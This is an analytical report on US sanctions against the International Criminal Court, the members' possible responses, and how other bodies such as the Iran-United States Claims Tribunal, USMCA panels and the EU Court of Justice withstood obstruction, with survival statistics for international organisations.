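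Foreign banks that ignore American sanctions risk losing access to the American financial system. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that the court could therefore lose banks and suppliers outside American jurisdiction. Even before the deadline, a partner organisation withdrew from a project to provide medical care to victims, which set the project back by more than a year, the director of the court's Trust Fund for Victims told the Associated Press. In September, before the listing, the members decided to move their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because the sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants out. They also shortened the session from eleven days to eight (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*).

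### How the court has prepared

The court has been reducing its dependence on American companies. It has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, ended its contract with a French insurer and paid staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. However, Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of a New York Times report says the insurer ended the relationship. Japan, the largest contributor, is paying its 2027 share early, enough to cover nearly two months of spending, according to UA.News' *ICC President Akane to urge states to support court after US sanctions*.

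Advance payments help the court only as long as a bank will hold the money. Members hope to settle the banking problem by mid-February, and one option is for the European Central Bank (ECB) to handle the court's funds. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* reports that Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights argue the ECB's statute already lets it serve international organisations. They also want publicly owned European banks with little American business to serve the sanctioned officials and rights groups. A central bank does not depend on American customers as a commercial bank does, and sanctioning it would be a far more serious step than sanctioning a court.

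Rights groups also want the EU to apply its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. According to IO+, a European fine would rarely outweigh the risk of violating American sanctions for a bank such as ING or ABN AMRO. When the EU extended the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran anyway. European governments then built a payment channel, which completed one transaction before it closed in 2023.

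Another defence is to challenge the sanctions in American courts. On 11 August 2026 Human Rights Watch and three other groups sued in a federal court to strike them down. If they won, they could help the sanctioned court more than many diplomatic statements, because American banks and software companies would obey an American judge.

Governments have been more willing to object than to take risks. Seventy-nine states signed a statement of "unwavering support" for the ICC in February 2025, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2025), but Italy and Hungary were among the members that did not. Hungary announced two months later that it would leave. After the October listing, the members' executive committee called on the United States to revoke the sanctions immediately but announced no countermeasure (ICC, *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*).

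### The argument over citizens of non-members

Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can try citizens of member states for crimes committed anywhere. It can also try anyone, including citizens of non-members, for crimes on a member's territory. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the United States wants to limit the court to citizens of members. The main US argument is that a treaty cannot bind a state that never joined it. An American soldier accused of a war crime in Afghanistan could stand trial in The Hague even though the United States never agreed to this and American voters have no control over the prosecutor.

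Supporters of the court reply that it tries individuals and does not bind their governments. France can try an American tourist for a murder in Paris without Washington's consent. On this view, a member state can give an international court the same power to try crimes committed on its soil. The court is also supposed to step in only when national courts are unwilling or unable to act, so the United States can usually keep a case by investigating it properly.

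The comparison with the tourist has limits, because states that host foreign troops often agree that the soldiers' own country will try them, and a trial over official policy comes close to a judgment on the state itself. The American argument is strongest for serving heads of state, whom customary international law protects from prosecution in other countries' national courts. The Rome Statute gives them no such protection. The court's appeal judges held in 2019 that heads of state have no immunity before international courts, but some governments and lawyers dispute this. The Israeli warrants also raise a disagreement over whether Palestine, which the court accepted as a member in 2015, is a state that can give it jurisdiction.

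The United States has not applied its principle consistently. In 2023 the Biden administration began sharing evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine with the court, although Russia is not a member either. Critics can fairly call this selective, but the inconsistency does not make the legal argument wrong, and a new administration may sincerely disagree with the last one.

### What the members could offer

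Diplomats from the 125 member states met from 30 November with several ideas in circulation:

- One would exempt military personnel on international missions, including American troops, from prosecution, a diplomat told Reuters in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026).
- Another would clarify when the court can prosecute serving leaders of non-member states.
- Ambassadors discussed giving non-members extra notice before the court charges one of their citizens, Amnesty's secretary-general told the New York Times.
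- Kenya asked for higher thresholds and more diplomatic consultation before investigations of non-members' citizens, and for a forum where non-members could raise objections. It also wanted the court to step aside whenever a country runs its own independent investigation, as The Standard's *Kenya faces backlash over proposals to limit ICC powers* describes.

Extra notice would restrict the court least, though a warning might give suspects time to hide evidence. An exemption for troops would restrict it much more, and might also protect Russian soldiers unless the drafters defined "international missions" carefully. Kenya's test would change the present rule, which still lets the court act if a national investigation is not genuine.

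Amnesty called Kenya's speech shameful and warned against a system in which powerful countries escape justice by refusing consent. Alex Whiting, a former international prosecutor, argued that narrowing the court's jurisdiction would strengthen the complaint that it pursues only weaker states. The court once charged Kenya's president and deputy president over violence after the 2007 election. Kenya campaigned at the time for immunity for serving leaders, but it never left the court.

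Nobody had a concrete plan to amend the Rome Statute. If members cannot reach consensus, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of them, or 84 of 125. A change to the rules on jurisdiction or immunity then generally needs ratification by seven-eighths, or 110. According to Infokava, the first vote could not come before December 2027. The main licence expires eight months earlier, so the United States is demanding a change that the members could not legally complete by its deadline. The ratification threshold also protects the court, because 16 members could block such an amendment by not ratifying it. A resolution that "clarified" the existing rules would be quicker, but the judges would not have to follow it.

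*ICC annual meeting in The Hague* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that the Dutch government, which hosts the court, wants to explore a diplomatic solution and insists that the court's independence is not negotiable. The Dutch had not begun direct talks with Washington. Diplomats expected the meeting to settle who might lead such talks, but not what reforms to offer. By 4 December, three days before the session was due to end, the members had elected Kenya's Njoki Ndung'u to a nine-year term as a judge, but press reports described no agreed response to the American demands.

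### Pressure on members to leave

The United States is also trying to shrink the court's membership. It urged its NATO allies to leave the Rome Statute, according to three diplomats cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US moves against ICC, calls for NATO allies to withdraw*. *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 Trump called on every member to leave. ABC News counts seven countries that have announced withdrawals in the past year, and Chad cited the United States. UA.News counts seven since July, including Venezuela, whose conduct the court has been investigating. Some governments therefore have their own reasons to leave, and American encouragement may only make leaving easier.

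Withdrawal from the International Criminal Court takes effect after a year and does not cancel the court's power over earlier crimes. President Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out in 2019, when the prosecutor was already examining his war on drugs. A later Philippine government surrendered him in March 2025, and his trial opened on 30 November 2026. So a leader who withdraws his country from the court gains little unless his successors also protect him.

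On 19 November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (White House, 2026). They called state consent and the immunities of officials "of paramount importance" and agreed that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. None of the three countries is a member of the ICC. The ICC has issued an arrest warrant for Putin over the alleged deportation of Ukrainian children. Xi faces no warrant, but China had already relied on state consent when it rejected the South China Sea award.

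IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin* reports that the declaration creates no immunity and does not change the Rome Statute, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. The declaration may still matter to countries deciding whether to stay in the court, because three permanent members of the Security Council now agree publicly that the court has gone too far. Two months earlier, the three had been quarrelling in the Council over Iran.

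### What the United States has gained and paid

So far the International Criminal Court has not given way on its central cases. Its warrants for Netanyahu and Putin stand, and in October 2025 its judges convicted a former militia leader of crimes in Darfur (Human Rights Watch, *International Criminal Court*, 2025). But US pressure has led the court's members to debate narrowing its powers and has made governments, companies and charities more cautious about helping it.

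The United States has suffered little for sanctioning the ICC. It is not a member, so it has no membership benefits to lose, and no other state has penalized it. The greater harm may come later, if European institutions conclude that they cannot safely depend on American software and payment systems. Microsoft sells far too little to the ICC to be hurt by losing its business, but a general move to European suppliers would cost American firms more and would also weaken the next set of American sanctions.

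Trump said on 20 November that the court has "fake power" because it has no strength behind it (Magid, 2026, *Trump touts joint statement issued by US, China and Russia*). The court has no police, but its warrants do restrict the people they name. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa because the country would have had a duty to arrest him. So much effort to dismantle the court also suggests that it has some power.

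If the court has found a bank by 7 April 2027, it could probably keep holding trials in The Hague, though with fewer suppliers and more expensive workarounds. Without one, it may be unable to pay its staff, even though its judges remain in office, its mandate is in force and most of its members still support it.

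## Bodies that kept working against a powerful party

The International Criminal Court may lose its bank because the United States has so much control over international payments. When Iran and the United States created a claims tribunal in 1981, they put the money for its awards into a Dutch account before the tribunal had decided a case. The tribunal was still sitting in 2026, when the two countries were at war. Trade panels in North America and the European Union's Court of Justice have also kept working despite serious resistance, though it did not always come from the strongest party.

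### A tribunal between enemies

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Algeria mediated a settlement, which both governments accepted in January 1981. Iran freed the 52 hostages. The United States agreed to return the assets and to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran in American courts. The companies could instead take their claims to a new body in The Hague, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, according to the tribunal's own history.

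The Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981) gives the Tribunal nine members. Iran and the United States each appoint three, and those six choose the other three from other countries. If the six cannot agree, either government can ask an appointing authority to choose. If the appointing authority resigns, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an older institution in The Hague, can name a new one. Most cases go to a chamber of one Iranian, one American and one member from a third country, who usually has the deciding vote.

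The declaration makes awards final and lets a winner enforce them in the courts of any country. The two governments share the running costs equally. The declaration has no clause on expiry or withdrawal, so neither government can wait for the mandate to end.

In an early challenge, *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982), Iran alleged that Nils Mangård, a Swedish member, was not neutral and claimed that it could disqualify him by its own decision. The question went to the appointing authority, Charles Moons, who headed the Dutch Supreme Court, and Mangård kept his seat.

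The next year an Iranian member, Shafei Shafeiei, did not sign several awards. He complained to the Tribunal's president in August 1983 that his two colleagues had acted illegally in his absence. But withholding his signature couldn't block an award, because the rules let two members of a chamber decide a case, and an award was valid without the third signature if it included the reason the signature was missing.

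### The assault on a judge

On 3 September 1984 Shafeiei and another Iranian member, Mahmoud Kashani, physically attacked Mangård to keep him out of the Tribunal. The Tribunal suspended its proceedings two days later. President Reagan described the episode to Congress on 31 October, in a report now in the Reagan Library.

The Tribunal's president, Gunnar Lagergren, was about to leave, and the six members appointed by the governments had failed to agree on a successor. The United States had then asked Moons to choose one, and on 1 September he appointed Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel, a West German law professor. Without an appointing authority, the president's seat might have been empty when the Tribunal faced the assault, and Iran's appointees would have had no reason to help fill it.

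The United States formally challenged the two attackers. Meanwhile a special chamber handled settlements and withdrawn claims, and issued 13 awards on terms the parties had agreed. Iran replaced both men on 29 November, and the Tribunal returned to full operation on 15 January 1985, when their successors took up their duties. Mangård then resigned, for personal reasons according to a second report in the Reagan Library (1985). Iran had tried to remove him three years earlier, so his resignation gave it the outcome it had wanted, but the Iranian and American members soon agreed on whom to invite in his place.

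The Tribunal made 33 final decisions in the six months before Reagan's October report, and 18, 25 and 29 in the next three half-years. By May 1986 the total was 223, of which 167 were awards in favour of American claimants, according to the Reagan Library (1986).

Iran and the United States both went on challenging judges they disliked. In *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*, Caplan reproduces challenges by each government, with decisions from 2010. Under the rules, the appointing authority decided these challenges, so a government that accused a judge of bias did not decide whether he stayed.

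### Money set aside in advance

The security account made it difficult for Iran to withhold payment. As the United States returned the frozen assets, half of each instalment went to Iran and half into the account, until the account held $1 billion. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), records that a bank was to hold the money in the name of Algeria's central bank, solely for the purpose of securing and paying awards.

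If the account's balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up. Suppose the account held $520 million and the Tribunal awarded an American company $50 million. Paying the company would reduce the balance to $470 million, and Iran would have to add at least $30 million.

By the end of September 1984, successful American claimants had received just over $306 million from the account. In 1990 the two governments settled American claims of less than $250,000 for a lump sum. An American commission then handled 3,066 claims and made 1,066 awards. The fund of $57.8 million covered the principal in full and about a third of the interest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*. Awards and settlements for Americans eventually totaled more than $2.5 billion.

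Iran stopped topping up the account in late 1992. In December 2000 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found that this was a breach and wrote that it expected Iran to comply, but Iran did not. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Tribunal therefore formally asked Iran to refill the account. It acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions, and it refused an American request to suspend Iran's claims until Iran paid.

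Iran replied that it had paid every award to private Americans and would add money if a new award required it. It argued that it had broken the letter of the rule but respected its purpose. That was a fair point about the claimants, but refilling the account still depended on Iran's cooperation. The first billion did not, because it came from assets that the United States already controlled. The running costs also depended on cooperation, and in the 1990s the United States brought a case to make Iran pay its half on time (U.S. House of Representatives, 1997).

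The United States never had to fund a matching account, so awards against Iran, the weaker party, were better protected than awards against the United States. In 2014 the Tribunal awarded Iran $842,468 for legal expenses in American courts, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. In 2020 it ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. It is unclear how far the United States has complied, according to Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*. The United States paid Iran $400 million in 2016 to partially settle another claim, but it did so by agreement, at almost the same time as Iran released five American prisoners.

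Iran had its own reasons to keep the Tribunal. Its pending claims there, mostly over military equipment the Shah bought before the revolution, are probably worth tens of billions of dollars. In 2026 it added a new case against the United States over sanctions and the bombing of its nuclear sites, according to ABNA's *Iran Sues the United States at the Hague Arbitration Court*. If Iran had walked out, it would have given up its best chance of a ruling on such claims.

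### Trade panels that could not form

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994, let the United States, Canada and Mexico take disputes to panels of five. The three governments were supposed to agree on a roster of up to 30 panelists. If a government failed to choose its share of a panel, a draw from the roster would fill those seats. A government could also reject any proposed panelist from outside the roster without giving a reason.

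For most of the years NAFTA was in force, the governments had no agreed roster of panelists, so a defendant could stall a case by rejecting the other side's candidates. The WTO's rules for appointing appeal judges have a similar gap, but NAFTA's could stop a case before anyone had heard it.

Mexico ran into this problem over sugar. It believed that NAFTA entitled it to sell much more sugar in the United States than American quotas allowed, and it requested a panel in 2000. The two governments never agreed on panelists, so no panel sat. In 2002 Mexico put a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which mainly hurt American corn syrup. The United States challenged the tax at the WTO. The WTO's judges did not accept the stalled NAFTA case as a reason to refuse the complaint, and the United States won. The two governments settled in 2006, and free trade in sugar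 and corn syrup began in 2008.

Only three NAFTA panels of this kind reported. The last, in 2001, ruled against the United States for keeping Mexican lorries off its roads. The United States still did not fully open its roads to them, and in 2009 Mexico put extra duties on about $2.4 billion of American goods. A new lorry programme followed in 2011. So even when a panel did form, changing American conduct could take a decade and require retaliation.

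### How the new agreement closed the gap

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA in July 2020. The text that the governments signed in 2018 kept the old weakness. Democrats in the House of Representatives, whose votes the agreement needed, wanted panels that could enforce its labour rules against Mexico, and the governments amended the text in December 2019:

- Each government names up to ten people for the roster. If the three do not agree on the whole list within a month, the roster consists of the people they have named.
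- The roster stays in force until the governments set up a new one.
- If the defendant refuses to take part in the draw that decides who picks the chair, the complaining government picks someone from the roster who is not its own citizen.

As under NAFTA, a complaining government that wins can retaliate without a vote. If the governments have not settled within 45 days of the final report, it may suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect.

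Five panels had reported under this procedure by the end of 2024, more than in NAFTA's entire history.

| Final report | Complaint | Who won | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | The United States against Canada's division of its dairy import quotas | United States | Canada changed the rules, and the United States challenged the new ones |
| February 2022 | Canada against American tariffs on solar products | Canada | The United States lifted the tariffs on Canadian products under an agreement that July |
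| December 2022 | Mexico and Canada against the American method of counting a car's regional content | Mexico and Canada | The United States kept its method, and neither winner retaliated |
| November 2023 | The United States against Canada's revised dairy rules | Canada | Canada had nothing to change |
| December 2024 | The United States against Mexico's limits on genetically modified corn | United States | Mexico withdrew the limits in February 2025 |

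The United States therefore lost three of the five cases. It was the defendant in two of those three, and it complied with one of the two rulings. In April 2024 it also lost a case under USMCA's separate procedure for labour rights at particular workplaces, because the panel found that it had no jurisdiction over a complaint about a Mexican mine.

The car case was probably the most valuable of these. A car escapes duties only if enough of its value comes from North America. Suppose its engine costs $4,000 and 80 per cent of that value is North American, enough for the engine itself to qualify as North American. Mexico and Canada wanted to count the full $4,000 towards the car's total, but the United States counted only $3,200. The panel agreed with Mexico and Canada, which could then have raised duties on American goods. They held back, perhaps because they feared American retaliation or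 did not want a quarrel before the agreement's 2026 review. The new rules guaranteed them a panel but did not make it any safer to retaliate against the United States.

### Exceptions and the 2026 review

USMCA also lets each government take measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security, and a panel would find it hard to dispute a government's judgment of what is necessary. The United States has used national security to justify tariffs on steel, aluminium, cars and wood products, and these can apply even to Canadian goods that meet all of USMCA's conditions. By November 2026, the United States was charging a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion worth of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026).

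Stone's argument about informal control applies here, although this exception is written into the treaty. A dominant member has less reason to attack the panels if it can set aside its obligations on the issues it cares about intensely. But the panels then have little power over the measures that hurt its partners most.

At the first joint review of USMCA, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted to extend the agreement by 16 years. The United States refused to renew it "in its current form", and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer promised further talks about the agreement's shortcomings and American trade deficits, according to FreightWaves' *USMCA enters uncertain future after U.S. rejects automatic renewal* (2026). The panels and other dispute rules remain unchanged for now, according to The National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews but Does Not Alter Current Trade*.

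The three governments will now review USMCA every year. It ends in 2036 unless they all agree to renew it, and any of them can leave sooner on six months' notice. The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) says the United States may use the annual reviews to press for concessions. A government can no longer block a panel by refusing to name panelists, but it can still leave the treaty that gives the panels their authority, or refuse to renew it. Mondaq's *Following July 1st Review, CUSMA Remains In Effect Until 2036* notes that if the United States left, the agreement would continue between Canada and Mexico. That would help them little, because each trades far more with the United States than with the other.

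### A court that works through national judges

The Court of Justice of the European Union relies less than most international courts on governments to carry out its rulings. A national judge who is unsure about a point of EU law can ask the Court, and the highest courts generally must. The national judge then decides the case according to the Court's answer and sets aside any national law that conflicts with EU law, so a government that wants to ignore the answer has to defy its own courts.

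The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also sue a government directly. If the government doesn't obey the judgment, the Court can impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. The Commission can deduct unpaid penalties from EU money the country would otherwise receive, so it doesn't have to wait for the government to pay.

Member governments appoint the Court's judges by common accord for six-year terms, so any one of them could block an appointment, much as at the WTO. But a judge stays in office until a successor takes up the post. Poland's judge, Marek Safjan, continued to serve after his term ended in October 2021 because the governments had not appointed a replacement.

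Poland gave the Court its hardest test. In 2018 a new law lowered the retirement age of Polish Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed about a third of them. The Court ordered Poland to suspend the law, and Poland reversed it within about two months. Poland resisted much longer over a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges, and an act of early 2020 exposed judges to punishment for applying EU law on judicial independence. The Polish government recognized that the Court depended on national judges, and put pressure on them instead of on the Court itself.

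In July 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work. Poland did not fully comply, and in October the Court set a penalty of €1 million a day, which it halved in April 2023. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money. The penalty totaled about €556 million by the time it ended in June 2023. The Commission also held back recovery funds, initially about €35 billion, until Poland met conditions on the independence of its judges.

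Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, but the Commission released most of the money only in 2024, after voters had chosen a new government that promised to restore the courts' independence. The lost money was one of many issues in the election. Financial pressure probably helped the Court outlast the government that opposed it, but for years it did not change that government's position.

Hungary is a clearer example of the EU collecting money from a government without changing that government's conduct. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disobeying an earlier judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission again made deductions. At the end of 2025 Hungary still had not changed its asylum rules.

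In December 2022 the member states had also suspended €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary over corruption risks, under a regulation that protects the EU budget. They did not need Hungary's agreement, because the regulation requires only a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU's older procedure for suspending a country's voting rights requires unanimity among the other members, and Poland and Hungary had promised to protect each other from it.

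But Hungary still had a veto on other matters. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion in separate funds, one day before a summit where EU leaders needed Hungary's consent to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms. Many members of the European Parliament suspected a bargain, and the Parliament sued the Commission over the payment.

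Neither Poland nor Hungary is a dominant member. Both receive more from the EU budget than they pay in, and together they account for only a small share of its economy. France and Germany are closer to being dominant, and the EU has been less successful at enforcing its rules against them. In 2003 both were breaking the EU's limit on budget deficits, and the other finance ministers voted to suspend the penalty procedure. The Court annulled part of that decision in 2004, but the governments loosened the rules the next year, and neither country ever paid a fine. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to accept an EU ruling on bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The next year, the Commission opened a case against Germany, then dropped it after the German government formally promised to respect EU law.

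The United Kingdom left the European Union partly to escape the authority of its Court of Justice. It voted to leave in June 2016 and had to accept the Court's authority until the end of 2020. The time and expense of leaving may have discouraged other members, but they did not stop the United Kingdom, which was large and determined.

### Judges who stay and cases that go on

A permanent member of the Security Council cannot empty the bench of the International Court of Justice as the United States emptied the Appellate Body. The Court's judges, like those of the EU's court, stay until their successors take over. Successors need a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the veto does not apply to their election. In 2017 the United Kingdom withdrew its candidate, a sitting judge who had a majority in the Council but could not win one in the Assembly. This left the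 Court without a British judge for the first time.

Some bodies can also continue a case when one party stays away, as the South China Sea tribunal did without China. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law before ruling against the absent party. This makes the ruling harder to dismiss as one-sided.

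Russia boycotted such a case after seizing the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, with 30 people on board in September 2013. That November the convention's permanent tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in exchange for a bond. Russia denied that the order bound it, but freed the people under an amnesty and released the ship the next year. Arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia settled for €2.7 million. Russia therefore complied in part while refusing to recognise the tribunal, perhaps because the sum was small and it had no further use for the ship.

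A current example comes from the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan. India declared that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" and asked for proceedings before a neutral expert to be suspended indefinitely, but the expert continued without India. He met Pakistan in Vienna in November 2025 and expects to give his final decision around 29 January 2027, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2026). His decision could matter if India returns to the treaty, but he cannot make India release water or share data.

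### Whether the design explains the survival

These bodies may have survived because nobody who could have destroyed them tried hard enough. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal dealt mostly with commercial claims that arose before 1981, and both governments expected to gain something from it. Poland and Hungary needed the EU's money. The United States can put far more pressure on Canada and Mexico through tariffs than it could by obstructing USMCA panels, and it brought three of the five USMCA cases itself.

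Whether a body counts as a survivor also depends on when it is judged. In 2015 the WTO Appellate Body was 20 years old and busy, and most lawyers would have called it a success. It already had the appointment rule that the United States later used against it. A body can have a weakness for decades before a member is both able and willing to exploit it.

The change from NAFTA to USMCA gives better evidence than a comparison of unrelated bodies, because the members and most of the trade stayed the same. Mexico could not get a panel on sugar under NAFTA's rule, but it got one on cars under USMCA's. However, the United States agreed to the new rule when Congress wanted working panels to use against Mexico. A government that accepts a rule against blocking panels may already have less desire to block them, so some of the improvement may come from that change of attitude rather than from the rule.

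We can be more confident about cases where a rule defeated a specific act of obstruction, because both the act and the rule are on record. When Iran's appointees did not agree on a new president for the Tribunal, Moons appointed one. When Shafeiei withheld his signature, the awards took effect anyway. These cases are good evidence that a rule can block one method of obstruction, but weak evidence that it would hold against a stronger state with other methods available.

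### Features that protected these bodies

Each feature in the table protects at least one of the five things an enforcement body cannot supply for itself, from people to fill its seats to states or courts that carry out its rulings.

| Feature | Case | What it protects | Its limit in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside appointment | Moons filled a seat on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal | People in its seats | China attacked the outside official's choices as biased |
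| Continuity in office | World Court and EU judges stay until replaced | People in its seats | A judge who stays can still face personal pressure, such as sanctions |
| Money pledged in advance | Iran's security account | Carrying out of rulings | Iran stopped refilling it in 1992 |
| Automatic effect | A USMCA winner can retaliate without a vote, and the snapback restored sanctions without one | Carrying out of rulings | Mexico and Canada did not retaliate over cars |
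| Execution by domestic courts | National judges apply EU rulings | Carrying out of rulings | Poland disciplined its judges |
| Permitted exceptions | USMCA's security clause | Jurisdiction and the mandate, by giving a strong member less reason to leave | American security tariffs largely escape the panels |
| Cost of leaving | EU membership, and Iran's pending claims at the Tribunal | Jurisdiction over the parties | The United Kingdom left the EU anyway |

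## Statistics on which international bodies die and which last

The courts and councils that people write about are a biased sample, because bodies that never provoked a strong state, or whose members quietly abandoned them, rarely get a detailed history. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by listing every international organisation they can find and recording which ones ended.

### How often organisations end

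*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) lists 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ended. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades of their founding.

Other organisations took over from 61 of the 218, members dissolved 58, and 40 merged with or joined another body. Another 48 faded away; she assumed this had happened when a body had been inactive for ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

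She then compared the organisations that ended with those still alive at the same age, to see which traits were associated with a higher risk of ending. European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. But this difference was no longer statistically significant when she counted mergers and replacements as survival, so reorganisation seems to explain much of it. Each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, though she warns that successful organisations also attract members.

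Her figures imply that courts' risk of ending is about 1.8 times that of economic organisations. The margin of error runs from about half the risk to six times the risk, so the data are too imprecise to show whether courts are more fragile. Her later article, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), lists judicial and security bodies as the types with the highest death rates, but the same uncertainty applies to the judicial bodies.

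That article attributes most deaths to outside shocks, such as world wars, the Great Depression and decolonisation. Organisations coped worse if they were young, had few members or lacked central machinery, measured by their provisions for settling disputes, monitoring members and enforcing rules. The last finding is encouraging for enforcement bodies, but it concerns the survival of whole organisations, and the WTO still exists although its appeal court no longer functions.

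One of her case studies is the Bank for International Settlements, which a dominant state tried to abolish. Founded in 1930 to handle German war reparations, the Bank did business during the Second World War that helped Germany. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, led by the United States and Britain, called for its liquidation "at the earliest possible moment". But the Bank had its own income, which, like the money in Iran's security account, an opponent could not easily withhold. European central bankers also found the Bank useful and lobbied for it. It agreed in 1948 to hand over looted gold, the demand for its liquidation was dropped, and it still operates.

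Her rules exclude most of the bodies that dominant states have disabled. She counts only organisations that states founded directly, which leaves out the Appellate Body and the Security Council's missions and expert panels. She also requires at least three member states, which leaves out the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. She notes that bodies created by other organisations died at a significantly higher rate in the 1980s and early 1990s, so her figures probably understate the danger to a panel or court inside a larger organisation.

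### Organisations that exist without working

An organisation can also survive in name only. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and sorted them by whether they still met and whether their members traded at least as much with each other as one would expect from their size, distance, language and colonial history.

If this calculation predicts $10 billion of trade among an organisation's members, but they trade only $8 billion and the organisation keeps meeting, Gray calls it a zombie. Across the years she studied, about 52 per cent of organisations were alive, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead. An organisation could also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding summits in 1994 after Libya refused to take its turn as chair, but she counts it as alive again by 2013.

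Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act without constant direction from governments, and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees there. This is an indirect measure of staff quality, but it helps answer the common objection that states may deliberately give weak staff to organisations they want to fail. For example, Caribbean governments put their trade organisation's headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous for the region, and they could hardly have planned the later decline that made recruitment difficult.

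Trade is a rough guide to whether an organisation works, since members may trade less than predicted for reasons the organisation cannot control. Gray's test would also miss the failure of a court, because it would count an organisation as alive if its members met often and traded heavily, even if every seat on its appeal court were empty.

### Which features go with survival

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) asked whether the way states design an organisation affects how long it lasts. They sampled 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, choosing most at random and adding a few prominent ones. Of these, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced, nine had joined another organisation and 89 were still alive.

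The clearest difference was in staff size. Organisations with more than 50 employees had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of death of smaller ones, depending on the model. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Staff can broker compromises or find new tasks and donors. For example, when the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more.

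But a large staff may also be a sign that powerful states value an organisation, in which case the states' support is what keeps it alive. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only that size and survival are related. They also lacked exact staff numbers for 50 of the 150 organisations, most often for those that had ended.

The researchers found no detectable effect on survival from whether the founding treaty let members leave or opt out, worded the organisation's mandate loosely, let members amend the treaty, or required them to renew it. They had expected such flexibility to help organisations last longer by letting them adapt when circumstances change. Organisations that voted by majority were more likely to die in their first years than those that needed consensus, but less likely to die after about ten years, perhaps because stable voting coalitions take time to form.

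Wars between members and the distribution of power among them had no detectable effect on whether international organisations died. An abstract for *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones. A dominant member's opposition to a large organisation is therefore unlikely to end in its formal death.

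### What happens when members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 488 cases of states leaving international organisations since 1914. It concludes that states usually leave to obtain changes, that leaving harms them, and that they often return. Disagreement with other members and departures by allied states explained the roughly 200 departures between 1945 and 2014 better than nationalism did, although later research gives nationalism a larger role.

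Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, are sceptical that withdrawals generally kill an organisation. An earlier working paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reports that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. But when the strongest state in a region leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and that state often returns after reforms.

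Losing a dominant member could still be harmful. Such a state may be more willing to leave an organisation that others will keep going, since it can then rejoin on better terms. An organisation that met the state's demands would also count as a survivor, even if the concessions had removed its power to enforce anything.

The political scientist Tim Heinkelmann-Wild has studied what happens when the United States stops supporting institutions it helped create. His *ExitUS Dataset* shows that the country has done this more often than people assume, and not only in recent years or under presidents who preferred to act alone. Some of the institutions decayed and others held up. He argues in *After Exit* that institutions are more likely to hold up when other states are willing and able to lead.

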